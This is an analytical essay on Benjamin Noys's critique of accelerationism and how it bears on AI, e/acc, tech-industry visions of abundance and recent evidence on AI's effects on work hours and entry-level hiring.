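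This puts Noys closer to *Inventing the Future* than his hostility to accelerationism suggests. Both a basic income and free public services make people depend less on a job to live. A person with a basic income still has to buy housing and medicine on the market, and landlords may raise rents when tenants have more money. Free housing or health care avoids this problem but gives people less choice about what they receive. Noys does not compare the two policies, and his argument is compatible with having both.

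The Italian theorist Franco "Bifo" Berardi called for a politics of exhaustion and "frugal expectations". Noys rejects this, answering that many people already have frugal expectations because they are paying for the financial crisis. He finds more promise in the American critic Timothy Brennan, who saw in Cuba the pleasures of a slower pace, with fewer goods and less advertising, and so at least offers people something to enjoy. But Noys notes that the socialism Brennan describes was already disappearing. Noys also rejects simply refusing to work, because the institutions that would keep people alive while they did so are missing.

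### The emergency brake

Walter Benjamin's emergency brake, the image behind this politics, comes from his notes for the essay "On the Concept of History" (1940). Benjamin was answering Marx, who had called revolutions the locomotives of world history. He was also criticizing the German Social Democrats, who had trusted technical progress to bring about socialism and so, he thought, failed to understand fascism.

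Noys traces the brake to a radio talk for children that Walter Benjamin gave in 1932 about the Tay Bridge disaster. In December 1879 the Scottish bridge collapsed in a storm, taking a passenger train with it. A second locomotive went out to investigate, and its driver saw the gap by moonlight and prevented another catastrophe by braking so hard that he nearly derailed. Noys takes from this that people must interrupt capitalist production before they can put its technology to different uses. He does not mean that they should give up making new things, or stop history at some agreeable point such as Swedish social democracy.

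His practical proposals fit this image badly. Public services, benefits and employment protection are the familiar aims of social democracy. The sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen used the word "decommodification" in 1990 to compare welfare states, and Sweden scored highest. Noys could reply that he wants these measures only as a first step, while Swedish governments treated them as a lasting arrangement. But he does not say how the campaigns he supports would lead to the larger interruption.

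The media theorist McKenzie Wark attacked the image itself in *The Drone of Minerva* (Public Seminar, 2014). After the Tay disaster, an inquiry examined the bridge's design and materials, and engineers learned to build better ones. Wark concluded that progress came from this patient technical and political work, and that defending services and working conditions "is not enough" without a theory of history that could inspire people to build new infrastructure. Wark also asked why Noys wanted to restore friction if the smooth merging of people and machines was only a fantasy. That question is easily answered, since Noys asks for a restored *sense* of friction, an awareness of resistance that already exists. Wark's first objection is harder to answer, because the driver needed his brake but braking could not rebuild the bridge.

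### Misery, agency and care

Land's insult for people who refuse to accelerate was "transcendental miserablism", the belief that the world has fallen into evil and that resentment is the only honest response. He aimed it at left-wing critics of capitalism in an essay that predates Noys's book, and advised going hard for capitalism. Noys replies that accelerationists also make plenty of misery and merely rename it *jouissance*. This is a fair criticism of Land, but it does not show that Noys offers anything more cheerful. Noys concedes that there is "not much consolation" in his own position and calls it "a place to start".

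Cunningham is more sympathetic. He calls the book excellent and accepts its main argument, about capital's dependence on its own barriers. But he also values the manifesto's return to planning and its ease with large, abstract systems, which the left will need if it wants to run a complex economy. His sharpest question for Srnicek and Williams is who would carry out their repurposing. They propose a left-wing version of the Mont Pelerin Society, the network of free-market thinkers that helped make neoliberalism respectable, and Cunningham finds this rather technocratic. Noys's answer, the workers and service users who already resist privatization, is somewhat better, but he does not explain how scattered groups of them could take control of an economy.

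Power accepts Noys's diagnosis of accelerationism as a symptom but adds a problem he barely discusses. Much necessary work is caring for children, the sick and the old, and machines can do only part of it. She cites the feminist scholar Silvia Federici, who objected that Marx's picture of people merely supervising machines leaves this labor out. Even a very rich society would have to decide who does this work and on what terms. Srnicek and Williams acknowledge in their book that people may not want to automate care, so their "full" automation is better understood as a direction than a literal end point.

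Power calls her proposal "decapitalism". She would take existing industrial, medical and communications technology away from those who control it and redistribute it, beginning with practical questions such as how long it would take to clean polluted water. Like Noys, she rejects a general call to slow down, but unlike him she lists specific tasks for technology.

### Robots or stagnation?

Full automation is an attractive demand partly because machines seem to be removing jobs anyway. The economic historian Aaron Benanav disputed this in *Automation and the Future of Work* (two essays in 2019, a book in 2020). He agreed that demand for labor was weak worldwide, but attributed this mainly to slow economic growth. Too many countries had built up manufacturing for the same markets, which hurt profits and investment, and no other sector had grown fast enough to replace industry. Displaced workers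 usually ended up in insecure, badly paid service jobs because few could afford to stay unemployed.

The reasoning is that employment grows at roughly the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of output per worker. If, for example, output grows by 4 percent a year and output per worker by 2 percent, employment grows by about 2 percent. If output growth falls to 1 percent while output per worker still rises by 2 percent, employment shrinks by about 1 percent, even though machines are improving no faster than before. Observers who look only at the lost jobs may blame robots.

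Benanav's account supports Noys's claim that the economy slowed while people talked of its unstoppable speed. It also weakens any argument for full automation that assumes machines were already eliminating jobs on a large scale in the 2010s. Srnicek and Williams could still defend their four demands as a way of reducing work, even if automation were slow. Benanav's evidence predates current AI systems, so it cannot settle how they will affect employment.

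He also thought that people could escape scarcity without full automation by sharing the necessary work among everyone able to do it and providing the essentials of life to all. Each person would then have more free time. This is decommodification on the scale of a whole society, but he explains who would do the remaining work, which Noys does not.

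## What the argument says about AI, automation and promised abundance

Noys published *Malign Velocities* in 2014, years before ChatGPT. He discusses language models in the second edition's preface, which the art journal e-flux published in November 2025. Most of the preface reviews a decade of theory, and its few paragraphs on AI appear to be all he has written on the subject. Anything more specific about AI has to be inferred from the original book.

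### The 2025 preface

Noys writes that the replacement of people by machines and the control of technology are older issues, and that the debates about language models show how pressing they remain. He thinks accelerationists were right to question the left's fear of technology but wrong to replace it with a love of technology that was "largely just an inversion". People can hold either attitude without asking who owns a particular machine or what it is for. Noys credits Harrison Fluss and Landon Frim with finding the same irrationalism, including a taste for myth, in accelerationists and in ecological thinkers such as Bruno Latour, in their book *Prometheus and Gaia* (2022).

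Noys treats Futurism as a warning. It had left-wing and right-wing branches, but he thinks they shared a politics of myth that turned technology "from a social reality into a mythic force". When people see technology as a mythic force, they lose sight of its owners, whom they could tax, regulate or strike against. Noys therefore calls merging with technology a "pseudo-solution", since it leaves open who controls what used to be called the means of production.

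Noys also says that in 2014 he underestimated Nietzsche's influence on accelerationism, and that his own work was vulnerable because it adopted a Nietzschean politics "that depended on will and choice". He does not say which passages he means, but the emergency brake is an obvious candidate, since someone has to decide to pull it. The preface recommends books by Domenico Losurdo and Georg Lukács for criticizing Nietzsche, which may improve Noys's philosophy but do not change his politics.

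### Effective accelerationism

Noys thinks accelerationism has survived best on the right. Some far-right attackers use the word for violence meant to speed up social conflict. In the technology industry it has returned as effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose supporters want AI developed as fast as possible with little regulation. Noys says the movement borrows from Nick Land and from science fiction, and that it hopes to transcend the body, which William Gibson called "the meat". Gibson meant his vision of corporations as sentient beings to be a nightmare, but e/acc presents it as a future to hope for.

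Guillaume Verdon launched e/acc on Twitter in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. Truthdig's hostile account, *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, sets out his reasoning. The universe is moving towards maximum entropy, or disorder. Verdon borrows the physicist Jeremy England's speculative theory that life arose because living things speed this up by using energy, and adds that intelligent creatures do it even better. Unlike England, he extends the idea to companies and capitalism. He concludes that people should follow the "will of the universe" by building powerful AI and spreading through space.

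Truthdig points out that even if every factual step were true, it would not follow that people ought to help. Entropy will also increase whether or not anyone tries to increase it. The argument is the clearest example of what Noys means by myth, because it presents a decision by investors and engineers as the wish of the cosmos.

E/acc's supporters also have more ordinary reasons for their views. According to *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic essay in The New Atlantis, they fear that an industry frightened of its own inventions will never deliver their benefits, and they think people learn about risks mainly by building things. The founders say they support work on aligning AI with human welfare and object only to letting fear direct it. Many also believe that competition is the best protection against a dangerous AI, because many good systems could counter a bad one. Noys does not answer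 these arguments, which could be wrong but are not mythical.

His diagnosis of accelerationism as a symptom of the misery of work also fits e/acc badly. In 2014 he was thinking of postgraduates who dreaded a lifetime of dull jobs. E/acc's admirers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the startup investor Y Combinator. The New Atlantis describes effective accelerationists as looking down on people stuck in cubicles and urging one another to build something hard. The prominent ones seem to enjoy their work, and investors among them stand to profit if technology companies grow faster. That explains their support for e/acc more simply than hidden distress would, although it may not explain the support of the movement's many anonymous followers.

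E/acc is also probably not mainly about merging. Verdon and a colleague wrote that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", which would allow machines to replace people without anyone fusing with them. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) interprets e/acc's aim as speeding up humanity's replacement. The 2014 book treated fusion and replacement as different fantasies, and the preface loses that distinction by putting both under "merging".

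Some accelerationists disown e/acc altogether. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) dismisses it as neoliberal market optimism under a new name, although the blogger still calls himself an accelerationist. Noys would probably agree about the optimism. But he argues that accelerationism converges with the capitalist marketplace in e/acc, so for him its commercial character is no reason to leave it out of the history.

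### Andreessen, Musk and Altman

Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 supports Noys's claim that the Futurist gesture has returned, though Noys does not mention it in his preface. Its closing list of "patron saints" includes Marinetti, Nietzsche and, as Sobchak notes in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, Land. Andreessen also adapts Marinetti's call, in the Futurist manifesto of 1909, for poetry to be a violent assault on the unknown, replacing "poetry" with "technology".

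The manifesto's economic case does not draw on Futurism. Andreessen argues that technology raises wages by raising productivity, and that work will never run out because human wants are infinite. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create and the rest goes to society. If that held for AI, it would matter much less who owned the machines. But most people have received their share as cheaper and better goods, which they bought with wages, so someone who has lost their wages has little reason to be reassured by the estimate.

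Vitalik Buterin, a friendlier critic and co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepted much of the optimism but rejected the reliance on markets. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that people must choose the direction because maximizing profit will not lead to the right one. Buterin is not a Marxist, so one can share Noys's worry about control without accepting his theory of capital.

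Andreessen promises endless jobs, but Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, says AI and robotics will make working "optional" in less than 20 years (Coacci, 2025, *Forget the four-day workweek, Elon Musk predicts you won’t have to work*). In July 2026 he brought part of the forecast forward, saying in an interview that "Money won't matter in 2036" (quoted in Oluka, 2026, *Elon Musk Says Money Will Become Irrelevant Within a Decade*).

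In The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, Musk predicts that AI systems will do most digital jobs and robots most physical ones, making goods so plentiful that falling prices will be a bigger problem than rising ones. Governments could then "issue people cheques" to provide a "universal high income". The mechanism is coherent, because if output doubled while total spending stayed the same, average prices would halve, and a government could hand out enough new money to double spending without causing overall inflation. But robots can't double the land in central London, so rents there might well rise as people received the checks.

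Musk's forecast that money will become meaningless fits poorly with his plan to send people money, unless the checks are for the years of transition. A harder problem is who would control the machines. SpaceX's stock market listing in June 2026 briefly made Musk a trillionaire, the world's first (Rogelberg, 2026), and he holds more than 80 percent of the company's voting shares. He says he would be fine with paying trillions in tax, but people living on the checks would have a say in what the machines made only through a government that could tax and regulate the machines' owners.

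Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, trace such visions partly to Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which Musk, Jeff Bezos and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all admire. In the novels, superintelligent machines called Minds look after people who don't need to work or use money. Banks was a socialist, and Boucher and McAvan find it odd that his admirers include opponents of unions and advocates of a 72-hour working week. They also criticize the novels because the benevolent Minds make democratic politics seem unnecessary. This is close to Noys's complaint about myth. The novels imagine abundance after the struggle over ownership has disappeared, and readers can enjoy it without asking how that happened.

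The wish to merge has become a business too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in a 2017 essay, "The Merge", that joining with AI was probably humanity's best case, because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. In January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded to link brains and computers. Musk has given a similar reason for his brain-implant company, Neuralink, whose first users were paralyzed people who wanted to control a computer by thought.

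Noys's account of fusion as an escape from miserable work does not address Altman's argument, which is about survival. It is even less of an objection to a paralyzed person's wish to move a cursor, since that person would welcome less friction. His question about control does apply, and more strongly to implants than to lathes. A worker can leave a lathe at the end of a shift, but someone who needed an implant to keep a job would depend on its manufacturer for repairs and updates at home too, and might have to accept whatever terms came with them.

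### Has the dynamism become real?

In 2014 Noys wrote that new computing technologies gave capitalism an "image of dynamism" while returns on investment fell. AI's recent progress at paid work makes this claim harder to defend. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as design, architecture and data analysis, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2.

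That is a sixteenfold rise in about a year, on work clients had paid for. The agent still fell short on more than half of the projects, and freelance projects come with a written brief and a clear end, which many jobs lack. But the technology can now complete too much of this work to be dismissed as a mere show of speed.

The economic part of the thesis is a separate matter. A machine may be able to do a job long before firms reorganize around it, and total output may grow slowly even while some kinds of work change fast. Finance can also still run ahead of production, as Noys described. SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI company, reached a value of $2.6 trillion within days of its listing and had fallen to $1.6 trillion by late July. We can learn something about investors' expectations from such a large change within weeks, but hardly anything about what the company could make.

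Noys can therefore still be suspicious of financial excitement, but he can no longer rely on the machines being less capable than their admirers claim. His case against accelerationism now depends more on control, which the 2025 preface emphasizes.

### Longer hours and fewer first jobs

Noys offered no figures for his claim that many people work longer and harder. Economists have since measured some early effects of AI on hours, pay and hiring, and their results differ.

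Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or working hours in Denmark. In late 2023 and 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including some that seemed very open to automation. They linked the answers to official employment records and compared workers who adopted chatbots with those who did not, before and after the technology arrived. Chatbots saved users about 3 percent of their time on average, but neither earnings nor recorded hours measurably rose or fell in any occupation. The estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent.

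Wei Jiang and colleagues (2025) reported findings closer to Noys's claim. They used diaries in which Americans recorded how they spent their day, from 2004 to 2023, and compared occupations by how far AI could assist with or perform their tasks. In the more exposed occupations, working hours rose and leisure fell, including after the release of ChatGPT. Jiang and colleagues argue that AI made each hour of work more productive and easier to monitor, so there was more reason to work longer. The effect was stronger where competition left workers little power to keep the gains.

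The two results are compatible. Diaries can record an evening spent answering messages, which payroll records miss. Danish unions also negotiate hours for much of the workforce, while most Americans have no union, but neither team tested whether unions explain the difference. If they do, Noys would need to qualify his claim to say that AI lengthens the working day where employers can set the terms and has less effect where workers can resist. That version would fit his argument about friction better than his original sentence does.

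The evidence of harm is stronger for people looking for a first job. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) studied the records of ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. From late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay changed little, so firms seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer beginners. The researchers controlled for shocks that affected a whole firm, but the study was not an experiment, and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the fall.

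The postgraduates Noys described in 2014 dreaded trivial work, and some of their successors have reason to fear they won't be offered even that kind of work. This supports his claim that labor-saving machines hurt people who depend on wages, even when the machines are good. It doesn't show that total employment is falling. The data in all three studies also predate the AI agents of 2026, so they can't rule out much larger effects now.

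The novelist and critic Cory Doctorow thinks AI companies are selling the large-scale replacement of workers. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2025), he says they promise investors that a boss will replace a worker with AI, keep half the salary and pay the other half to the AI company. For a salary of $60,000, each would get $30,000. This is a polemic about a sales pitch, not a measurement, but it adds the AI company, which was missing from the earlier example of the automating firm. Once every employer does the same, competition should force them to pass their $30,000 on to customers as lower prices, but the AI company could keep its share for as long as it had few rivals.

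### Friction and the pace of change

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026) that AI will be transformative, but that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on the abilities of the models. Noys also denies that people and machines fit together smoothly, but the friction he describes comes mainly from conflict, which could arise if nurses refused to fill the time that software saves them with extra patients. Kapoor and his colleagues are concerned with delays caused by institutions. For example, a hospital may take years to adopt a diagnostic system because nobody has settled who is liable for its mistakes.

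The Danish evidence fits the institutional view better. Most employers there encouraged chatbots and many trained people to use them, yet pay and hours barely moved. Humlum and Vestergaard attribute this to small time savings and to how little of the gain reached wages, and there was no sign that workers were holding the technology back. Noys's idea is more useful for explaining who benefits once a machine works well. Better rules and training can remove the hospital's delay, but the nurses will still disagree with their managers about how to use the time saved.

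### If machines could do nearly all paid work

In Marx's theory, profit would disappear if nobody worked. Testing this would require a whole automated economy, because Marxists can attribute a single automated factory's profit to value created by workers elsewhere. If owners kept making large profits with hardly any employees anywhere, that would show that capital can do without living labor, and Noys would have to give up the claim that the moving contradiction is a permanent feature of capitalism.

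His simpler argument about dependence would become more important. People who now need a wage would need another means of support. Decommodification, including free housing and health care, would help support nearly everyone, not just protect people who might lose their jobs. Musk's checks could provide some of this support, but a government that issued them could also cut them, and the recipients could not threaten to stop working.

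The most serious problem for Noys's politics is that strikes and sabotage work because employers need people, and full automation would end that need. Citizens could still vote, tax the owners, refuse permission for data centers or take the machines into public ownership. All of these depend on a state that answers to its citizens, about which Noys says little. The campaigns he recommends would also be easier to win before full automation, while nurses and programmers can still cause disruption by stopping work.
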